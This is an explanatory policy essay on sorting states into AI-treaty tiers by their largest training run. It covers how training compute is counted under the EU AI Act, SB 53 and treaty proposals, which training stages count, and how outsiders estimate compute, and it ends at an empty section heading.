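# Classifying States in an AI Treaty by Their Largest Training Run

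## What does it mean to classify a state by its largest training run?

An AI treaty could divide its member states into tiers, meaning groups of states with the same obligations, and put the heaviest obligations on the states where companies or governments build the most advanced AI. Such a treaty needs a rule for moving a state from one tier to another. One option is a largest-run trigger, which would move a state up a tier once the largest AI training run in that state passes a set size. Lawmakers and treaty drafters already use the size of training runs to identify AI models and the companies that make them, but none of the laws and treaty proposals discussed below contains a largest-run trigger. The evidence for and against one therefore has to come from similar rules.

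### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model is a program that applies a long series of mathematical operations to whatever a user enters. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, explains in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) how developers make one. They first design the model's structure, which at that point produces largely meaningless output. They then feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the output and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. A training run is the computation done in this second step.

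FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the arithmetic steps in that computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the FLOP used to train a model to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed corresponds to FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which describes the hardware and not the run. A slow cluster of chips working for a year can perform as many FLOP as a fast one working for a month.

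*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 of them would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under twelve days.

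### Why a treaty might have tiers

Very few states host work on this scale. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. In practice, only the United States and China produce such systems. Inspecting data centres, reviewing safety plans before training starts and guarding model weights against theft are expensive, and would achieve almost nothing in a state with no large training runs. If every member had the same duties, the drafters would have to make them either too heavy for most members or too light for the few that host large runs.

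The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a precedent. It gives states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 different duties from all the others, so a state's standing depends on one physical event. A largest-run trigger would work in the same way, except that new states could still join the upper tier, which the NPT's cut-off date prevents.

### The rule, stated exactly

Let R(s, t) be the set of training runs that the treaty attributes to state s up to time t, and let C(r) be the number of FLOP in run r. The state's score is the largest of these:

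M(s, t) = max { C(r) : r in R(s, t) }

State s belongs to the upper tier at time t if M(s, t) ≥ T, where T is the compute threshold. A treaty with three or more tiers would use several values of T.

Suppose T is 10²⁶ FLOP. State A has hosted a single run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and State B has hosted a hundred runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, which add up to forty-five times as much computation. Only State A moves to the upper tier, because the classification counts only each state's largest run. A state's score also never falls. A state that hosted one run above T and then shut its data centres would remain in the upper tier permanently, unless the treaty added a look-back window that excluded runs older than, say, five years.

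The formula is short because its symbols leave several hard choices open. C(r) depends on which computation counts as part of the run, since developers train a model in several stages and abandon some attempts along the way. (The EU counts more of this computation than most published estimates do.) Somebody also has to supply the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on numbers that developers report about themselves. The body that runs the treaty can reclassify a state only after it learns of the run, which may be long after the run took place. R(s, t) also depends on which state a run belongs to, and a company based in one state can rent chips in a second and employ engineers in a third.

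The remaining choice is the threshold, T. A fixed threshold catches more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted roughly 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above the higher one. They also tried a moving threshold that catches any model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and the count held steady at a median of 14 to 16 models a year. These counts do not show how many states would cross either kind of threshold, since one state may host many models, but the choice between them still matters for classifying states. With a fixed T, the upper tier can only grow, except when a look-back window releases a state. With a moving T, a state could also drop out because someone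 else trained a larger model.

### The case for the indicator

The arguments for counting FLOP come from writing about the regulation of models, and most of them survive the move to states.

FLOP can be counted, and counts from different makes of chip can be compared. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* contrasts this with data and algorithmic innovation, which are much harder to track. Two governments that distrust each other could at least agree on what exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP means, even if they disagreed about whether a particular run had done so.

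The figure is also available early. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data, and reserves the chips, before the run starts, so it can estimate in advance how many FLOP the run will take. The preamble to the EU's AI Act relies on this point. Nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence, argues that by the time a dangerous model is ready for testing it may be too late to contain it. If a treaty waited for test results, a state would move up only after its companies had finished the model that justified stricter duties. Counting FLOP would let the treaty move the state while the run was still being planned, but only if the drafters let planned runs count, and the formula above doesn't count them.

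Large training runs are also expensive. Estimates of the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra range from $70 million to $290 million. The chips come from a narrow supply chain. Belfield notes that many steps in it have only one to three companies, while the goods on the nuclear export-control lists have between six and 59 manufacturers. A state is therefore unlikely to cross a high threshold by accident, or without buying hardware in a way that others can see. This argument depends heavily on the threshold, T. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, which many organisations in many states could afford.

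The last attraction is political. Classification by FLOP count doesn't use ideology, alliances or income as criteria, so a state that moves up cannot easily complain that its rivals singled it out. The states above the line would still mostly be rich or trusted by chip exporters, because chips are expensive and governments restrict their export.

Classifying states by their largest training run assumes that the size of a run gives some indication of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, the resulting AI is. The two are related, but only loosely, and the relationship weakens as developers learn to do more with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, not as the final judgement.

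### What compute thresholds are attached to now

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set thresholds in FLOP. The most detailed of the four, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The other three are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), also set its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but would start regulating at 10²¹. The table lists these proposals alongside the main laws, including some that never took effect or are no longer in force.

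| Rule | Status | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Proposal, 2023 | 10²¹ | Regulation of the AI system and its developer |
| | | 10²⁴ | Prohibition of the system |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal, 2025 | 10²² | Approval and monitoring of the run |
| | | 10²⁴ | Prohibition of the run |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal, 2025 | 10²⁵ | Prohibition |
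| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal, 2025 | 10²⁵ | Licensing |
| | | 10²⁷ | Prohibition |
| Aguirre | Proposal, 2025 | 10²⁵ | Licensing |
| | | 10²⁷ | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; safety duties for the model's provider |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the government by the developer |
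| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | 10²⁶, if the computation cost over $100 million | Safety duties for the developer |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10²⁶ | Safety duties for the developer |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | Rescinded | 10²⁶ | Export licence for the weights of closed models |

The proposed thresholds for an outright ban alone span a factor of a thousand. Kumar and Manning use a figure of four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute for leading models over the decade to 2025, and at that rate a thousandfold gap equals between four and five years of growth. The thresholds differ because drafters want to stop different things. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ban below the level of models already in use, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs and they would rather err on the low side. We can't use these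 figures to decide where to draw a line between states, because that line has to separate states that need different duties, which is a different purpose from keeping training below a dangerous level.

In every row, the threshold applies to a training run, a model or system, or a developer. The treaty proposals require states to enforce the rule, and Miotti and Wasil's draft gives every state the same duties. Scher and colleagues make the United States and China the first members of the council that governs their agreement, but they choose them for their geopolitical weight and lead in AI, not because either has passed a threshold. Wider surveys show much the same. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP and describe the threshold as an "initial filter" for finding risky models. Some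 of this literature sorts AI systems into tiers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, does so using training compute as one of several indicators.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The nearest precedent for sorting states in AI policy is a US framework that counted FLOP but did not use the count to sort states. BIS issued it in January 2025, under the Biden administration, to control the spread of advanced chips and models. It put countries into three groups. Buyers in eighteen allied countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom, could generally get the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo remained under strict controls. All other countries could import chips up to a national allocation for 2025 to 2027, with more for companies that accepted security measures.

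BIS listed the allies by name and gave two criteria for inclusion: the government had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking, and local firms were likely to use AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its partners. Both criteria are judgements about trustworthiness and don't involve size. In the same document, BIS used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that would need an export licence. The rule therefore had both a compute threshold and country tiers, but BIS did not use one to define the other.

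On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the framework, BIS told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), objected among other things that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Commerce did not formally repeal the rule until 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* by the investment writer Gayed (2026). BIS still uses country lists. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It explains that BIS named these countries because of the risk that chips will be diverted.

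A largest-run trigger would still sort states into tiers, and the complaint in the 2025 announcement was about second-tier status itself. Supporters can argue that the trigger would remove a different grievance, because a published number would put a government in a lower group, not Washington's distrust. Belfield expects the same trouble over status for his own proposal, an "NPT for AI" under which only states that comply with agreed safeguards could import advanced chips. He concedes that critics may see it as an unfair divide, as they do the NPT, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits.

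### Moving the number from a model to a state

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that provides a model takes on duties when the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. That company chose the size of the run, knew the figure before anyone else and can train a smaller model next time. When a state's largest training run passes T, the duties fall on its government, and perhaps through it on every other laboratory and data centre in the country. The government may not have chosen the size of the run and may have no control over the next one. It may also not have known the figure that determines the state's classification, which is in a private company's records.

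Compute thresholds for models are attractive partly because anyone who can pay for a huge training run can also pay for compliance. This reasoning does not carry over to a state where a foreign company has trained a large model in a local data centre. The run shows that the company has money, but it does not give the state a competent AI regulator, and the company may be richer than the ministry that would have to supervise it.

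A state's tier also lasts beyond the training run that set it, and applies to everything that happens in the state while the tier is in force. A model threshold is applied to each model separately, so a mistake about one doesn't affect the next. A mistake about a state's tier would be harder to correct, because it would mean a dispute between the government and the treaty body, with other governments watching.

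The biggest change is in states' incentives. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* warns that data centres could move to places with lighter rules, since customers can use them remotely. Under a largest-run trigger, such a move might reclassify the state that received the data centre, so a government that wanted to stay in the lower tier would have reason to turn large runs away or avoid finding out about them. Under Belfield's scheme, a state improves its position by regulating well, whereas better regulation would not change M(s, t) for a state in the upper tier of a largest-run treaty.

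## Which computation counts as one run?

Developers rarely make a model in one uninterrupted computation. They pretrain it on a large body of text, train it further in several ways, and often use data that other models generated. C(r), the number of FLOP in a run, is therefore a sum over stages, and a treaty has to specify which stages count.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain a model and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, takes another 5 × 10²⁴, and generating synthetic data with AI models takes 1 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶. If T is 10²⁶, the run exceeds the threshold only if all four stages count. Without fine-tuning, the smallest stage, the total is exactly 10²⁶. That would still move the state up under the formula above,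 which requires "at least T", but not under a rule worded like California's SB 53, which requires an amount "greater than" the threshold.

### How the operations add up

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and during pretraining it tries to predict the next one. Each token takes a forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, and a backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust each weight. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass takes twice as many, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. That makes about six operations for every weight and every token:

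C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, P is the number used per token.

A developer can also estimate a run's computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed that goes into useful training work). The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

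The two methods can give different answers even when nobody has made a mistake. Developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. The Commission does not require developers to count this recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an association of large AI developers, also leaves it out, because it saves memory without making the model more capable. If a developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per weight and token instead of six. An inspector who read the raw count off the chips would put the pretraining in the example at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third more than the developer's correct figure.

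The word "operation" needs a definition. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that step as two operations, because chip specifications usually do. A government that counted it as one would report half as many FLOP for the same run.

### Pretraining alone, or later training too

Every counting rule includes pretraining, and until recently it made little difference whether a rule included anything else. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for counting pretraining alone, for three reasons. First, the research linking compute to performance measured pretraining compute, so nobody knew what the total across all stages would predict. Second, fine-tuning usually took about one per cent as much computation as pretraining, and about 14 per cent in the largest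 case they knew, excluding a small robotics model. Third, developers fine-tune the same pretrained model again and again, often at companies that had no part in the pretraining, so somebody would have to recalculate the total each time.

The first of these reasons still has some force. A FLOP of RL does not have the same effect as a FLOP of pretraining, so the meaning of their sum is unclear. Endless re-measurement is less of a problem for a largest-run trigger than for a law about models, because a state's score depends only on its largest run and the treaty body can ignore thousands of small fine-tunes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar simplification for developers, who would report only the best variant of each base model every six months, say. A treaty would have to ask for the variant trained with the most FLOP, which may not be the one that does best on tests.

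The argument from size has weakened the most over time, because of RL, and lawmakers had already rejected it. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The European Commission goes further and, as a general rule, wants providers to count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It declines to give a complete list because methods change too quickly.

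The best argument for counting the later stages in a treaty is that leaving them out would make the rule easy to get around. If only pretraining counted, the state in the example would score 6 × 10²⁵, and its score would stay the same even if the developer did ten times as much RL.

A treaty could also set a separate limit on post-training (all training after pretraining). Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a ban that would limit whole runs and also prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The institute explains that the post-training limit also covers models trained before the agreement. People could keep using those models but could train them only a little further.

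A treaty with tiers could borrow the idea by moving a state up a tier when post-training alone exceeds, for instance, a tenth of T. The 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL and fine-tuning in the example would easily exceed that threshold. However, a developer could lower its post-training figure by calling some of its later training "continued pretraining", which would not change a single total.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

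RL's share of training compute has grown well beyond the one per cent that was typical of fine-tuning in 2024. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 had used more than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. Leading developers seldom publish the split, and these two figures are rough and differ by almost a factor of ten. In the example, RL uses half as much compute as pretraining, which is between the two figures.

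In pretraining, the text already exists and the model only has to learn from it. In RL, the model first has to produce its own material. It makes many attempts at a task, such as a proof or a piece of software, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing an attempt takes only forward passes, at about two operations per weight and token, and learning from it takes about six more. If the developer trains on a fraction f of the tokens that the model generates, the cost per weight and generated token is

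2 + 6f

If the developer trains on every attempt, f is 1 and the total is eight operations, a quarter of them for generation. If the developer keeps one token in ten, the total falls to 2.6 operations, 77 per cent of them for generation.

A rule's wording can therefore remove most of the RL from the count. The European Commission uses a narrow measure for ordinary general-purpose models, counting only computation that directly contributes to changing the weights, and the broad, cumulative measure for the 10²⁵ threshold. If a treaty copied the narrow wording and a developer read it as excluding generation, the counted RL in the example would fall from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 2.25 × 10²⁵ if f is 1, or to about 7 × 10²⁴ if f is one tenth. Either figure would bring the total below 10²⁶, even if the synthetic data still counted.

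The Commission's guidelines do not mention RL attempts by name, but their general rule covers them fairly clearly, since the attempts contribute to what the model can do. SB 53 mentions RL but doesn't specify whether that includes the attempts. A treaty should state explicitly whether they count, because they may use more FLOP than all of fine-tuning.

It is also unclear whether the computation used to score attempts counts toward a run. The Commission's guidelines let providers exclude the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade attempts, but do not specifically address running them. An attempt at a software task may involve compiling and testing code on ordinary processors, which neither the guidelines nor SB 53 addresses.

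RL also makes record-keeping harder. When a model generates an attempt for RL, the chips do much the same work as when it answers a customer. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, monitors would first establish whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, but RL involves both. To get an accurate total, a developer has to label the generation work as training when it happens, perhaps across several clusters.

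### Synthetic data and teacher models

The European Commission counts the forward passes that produced a private synthetic dataset, including those for samples the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer could not have picked the best ten without generating all 100. The same reasoning supports counting unsuccessful RL attempts.

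Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since a developer may not be able to tell it from other text on the internet. This exemption is reasonable for a company that downloads the data, but less so for the company that generated it. In the example, the developer could lower its total from 1.05 × 10²⁶ to 9.5 × 10²⁵ by publishing its synthetic dataset, without changing the model. A treaty could close this gap by counting any data that the developer generated or paid for, even if it later published the data.

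In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a larger teacher. The Commission leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. Including it would have strange results, because a student that took 10²⁴ FLOP would also be assigned the full 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train its teacher, as would every other student of that teacher. However, the student's own total may badly understate the computation that went into producing it.

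The exclusion often makes no difference to a state's classification. If companies trained the teacher and the student in the same state, the teacher's run already sets that state's score. The exclusion matters when the teacher was trained abroad, because a state could then host a strong student model and keep a low score.

### Failed runs and experiments

Developers run many small experiments before a large run, and some large runs fail. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions and branches because the final model contains nothing from them. The European Commission reaches a similar result by a different test. Computation need not count if it improves the model only through lessons that people learned, as when an exploratory project leads to a more efficient training method or an experiment fails and its results are discarded. This test doesn't settle whether computation counts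 when an AI agent runs the experiment and rewrites the training code itself. Providers may also leave out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because counting them would penalise developers for testing their models.

These exclusions make sense for judging a particular model but are harder to justify for classifying a state. If a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run in a country and the resulting model is useless, the country still has the chips, the electricity and quite possibly the engineers to try again next month. A treaty should count that run if it puts states in the upper tier because of what they could build next, but not if it does so because of the models they already have. Small experiments can be excluded in either case, however large their combined total, because the classification depends only on the largest run.

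If failed runs did not count, a developer could also abuse the rule by declaring a run a failure shortly before it reached T, saving the weights, and starting a "new" run from them. The Commission's guidelines prevent this by counting the computation that produced the existing weights toward the new model's total.

### The example under each rule

The table gives the example's total under each counting rule and compares it with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The totals are based on the assumption that any rule that counts RL also counts RL attempts.

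| Counting rule | Stages included | Total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| SB 53 | Pretraining, RL, fine-tuning | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| European Commission, synthetic data public | Pretraining, RL, fine-tuning | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| European Commission, synthetic data private | All four stages | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Even the last row is somewhat uncertain, because the Commission lets providers use any method they believe is accurate within 30 per cent of the figure they report. If the true total were 1.05 × 10²⁶, a provider could honestly report anything from about 8.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum lets developers ignore small terms only if these change the total by less than five per cent, though it also accepts rougher hardware-based estimates as a first step. A company that can talk to its regulator may be able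 to tolerate a 30 per cent margin, but two rival governments would find it much harder to accept when the figure decides which of them has the heavier duties.

Heim and Koessler thought that the exact method of measurement was not critical, because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. The highest total in the table is 1.75 times the lowest, and at that rate a developer covers the difference in just under five months. The choice of counting rule would therefore change the date of reclassification for the United States or China by less than five months. But a smaller state may have a single large cluster and no prospect of one four times the size. Its largest run could stay between 6 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ for years, and its tier would depend on the counting rule throughout.

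### Number formats

Storing numbers in fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count the two kinds of operation equally, and SB 53 does not weight them differently.

The Forum favours counting operations equally in every number format on the grounds that capability depends mainly on how many operations are used. Equal counting also makes a treaty harder to evade. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, a developer could switch to 8-bit, train much the same model and report half the total. However, equal counting makes the threshold T easier to reach as developers adopt lower-precision formats. A data centre that needed six months to pass T in 16-bit arithmetic might need three in 8-bit with the same chips.

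Anyone estimating a run's computation from its hardware also has to know which number format the run used. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer had used 8-bit arithmetic throughout at the same utilisation, the total would be twice as high.

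The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate depends on the same choice. It implies that each chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second, which is its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and half its peak in 8-bit. No real training run uses all of a chip's peak speed, so the estimate makes sense only for 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, the run would take about four years.

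The drafters should also avoid writing "floating-point" if they mean to count all arithmetic operations. The AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, while SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations". Heim and Koessler deliberately wrote about operations in general because training might one day move away from floating-point numbers. A treaty that counted only floating-point operations would give developers a reason to switch.

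### Model families

Many developers keep training a model after releasing it. They continue its pretraining on newer text, add more RL, and sell the result under a new version number. Suppose the first version takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each of four later versions adds 1.2 × 10²⁵. If each round of training counts as a separate run, the state's score stays at 6 × 10²⁵. If the computation accumulates, the fairly modest fourth update brings the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶ and moves the state up, perhaps two years after the original pretraining.

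The European Commission counts the computation used for a model's large pretraining run and for everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, even after release. This is also the sensible choice for a treaty, because a new version keeps most of what the earlier ones learned. Having many versions doesn't inflate a state's classification, since only the largest total counts.

Developers sometimes merge two models by combining their weights, which makes the count less clear. The Commission counts the computation behind both models, but the guidelines do not say how to count computation that the two share. Suppose both models come from the same base, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and each then had another 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own training. The merged model's total is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the base counts once and 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it counts twice. Counting the base once is surely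 right, since the developer performed that computation only once, but the treaty would have to say so.

A different problem arises when one company builds on another company's model. If the second company's total always included the compute used to train the original model, somebody could download the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fine-tune it on a single machine and push their country into the upper tier. If the total never included that compute, a company could add 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL to a foreign model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its state would stay below a threshold of 10²⁶.

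Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider responsible for it in the EU only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the modification must instead take more than a third of the relevant legal threshold. The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. It expected few modifications to meet this condition in 2025. The rule is an interpretation and could change. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority.

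A treaty could use the same proportion to decide when a modified model's total includes the computation used to train the original. The person with a single machine would then have no effect on their country's tier, while the company that doubled the computation behind a foreign model would give its state a score of 1.8 × 10²⁶. Developers could still avoid the rule by making changes in small steps. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent to the computation behind the model they received, the total would more than double without any of them crossing the threshold.

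Continued training also complicates the look-back window, because a model family has no single training date. If the treaty dated the family by its original pretraining, a state could leave the upper tier while its companies were still improving and selling the model. If the treaty used the latest update, one small fine-tune a year would keep the state in the upper tier indefinitely.

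## How accurately can outsiders estimate the size of a run?

A developer can calculate C(r) from its own records. Outsiders, including rival governments and the treaty body, have to estimate it from what the developer chooses to publish and what anyone can observe, such as data centers and the model's test scores and price. Estimates based on a model's size or chip-hours are usually good, but they require the developer to publish those figures. Estimates based on test scores, prices or electricity use depend less on the developer's disclosures, but they can easily put a run on the wrong side of a threshold.

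### Counting from the model and its data

To apply C ≈ 6 × P × D, an outsider needs P, the number of weights used per token, and D, the number of training tokens. If the developer has released the weights, anyone can count them. In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, Epoch AI prefers this method whenever both numbers are available, because estimating from hardware requires an extra assumption about utilisation.

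The number of weights, P, is easy to get wrong for models that use only some of their weights for each token. If a model uses an eighth of its weights and an analyst puts the full number into the formula, the estimate comes out eight times too high. The number of training tokens, D, is even harder to estimate, since nobody can count them by looking at the finished model. The analyst also has to add the compute used for reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out.

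### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method starts from the chips instead:

C ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Epoch AI uses the image model iGPT-L as an example. OpenAI reported that training it took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. OpenAI did not state the number format or the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which the V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, and 30 per cent utilisation. This gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

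Uncertainty about utilisation causes relatively small errors. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent, so a wrong guess within that range changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. An unknown number format can matter more. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, for which missing details about the arithmetic could change the total fourfold. The largest errors come from guessing the number of chips and the length of the run when the developer has published neither. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports of both.

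Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good check, because Meta published enough to try both methods. The model has 405 billion weights, uses all of them for every token, and processed 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 time. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, those hours could have produced 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which agrees with the earlier figure if utilisation was about 35 per cent. An analyst who had only the chip-hours and assumed the usual utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent would have estimated the run at between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is accurate enough for a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, though it all depends on Meta having reported its tokens and hours truthfully.

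### Working back from test scores

Developers of closed models often publish none of these numbers. Analysts can then estimate the size of a run from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, because models trained with more computation tend to score higher.

Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores for many entries in its mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute it knew. To estimate a new model's compute, it found the compute that matched the model's score on each curve and took the median across benchmarks.

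Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating them as if it didn't. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90 per cent interval for the error ran from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method also put two models above the EU's legal threshold when they were actually below it. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a smaller Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ but was estimated at 2.0 × 10²⁵.

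Estimating a run's size from a model's scores can go wrong mainly because developers keep learning to get more from the same computation. If a new model was trained with better methods than the reference models, it scores higher for the same computation, and the estimate is too high. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because that model came out later than the others and the figure would probably have been too high. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation while answering, so their scores don't have the same relationship to training computation.

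Estimating FLOP from test scores would be circular for a treaty whose drafters chose FLOP to avoid depending on tests. The treaty body would be classifying states by test scores, with an added source of error. For much the same reason, Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute relates to benchmark performance.

### Price, spending and electricity

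Analysts can also estimate a run's size from its cost. They divide the cost by the hourly price of one chip to get chip-hours, then continue as in the hardware method. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, a French model, using the rental prices of the cloud company Scaleway, and got 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A slightly higher rental price would have put the estimate below the EU's threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, from which it estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. The main difficulty is knowing what a quoted sum covers. It may or may not include failed attempts and staff, and a company that owns its chips pays a different price from one that rents them.

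Analysts can also estimate a run's size less directly, from the price customers pay to use the model. A larger model costs more to run, so an analyst can assume a profit margin, infer the running cost, and use that to estimate the number of weights, P. The analyst then has to guess the number of training tokens, D, usually by assuming that the developer used some standard number of tokens per weight. Each step relies on an assumption that nobody outside the company can check.

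Analysts can estimate how many chips a site holds from its power supply. Epoch AI's formula multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership gives a simpler figure of roughly twice the rated power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so it needs about 1.4 kilowatts. A supply of 100 megawatts is therefore enough for about 73,000 of them. The estimate depends on guessing the chip model correctly, because models differ greatly in how much work they do per watt. Even a perfect chip count would not show how many of the chips worked on a particular run, or for how long.

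### How wide the errors are

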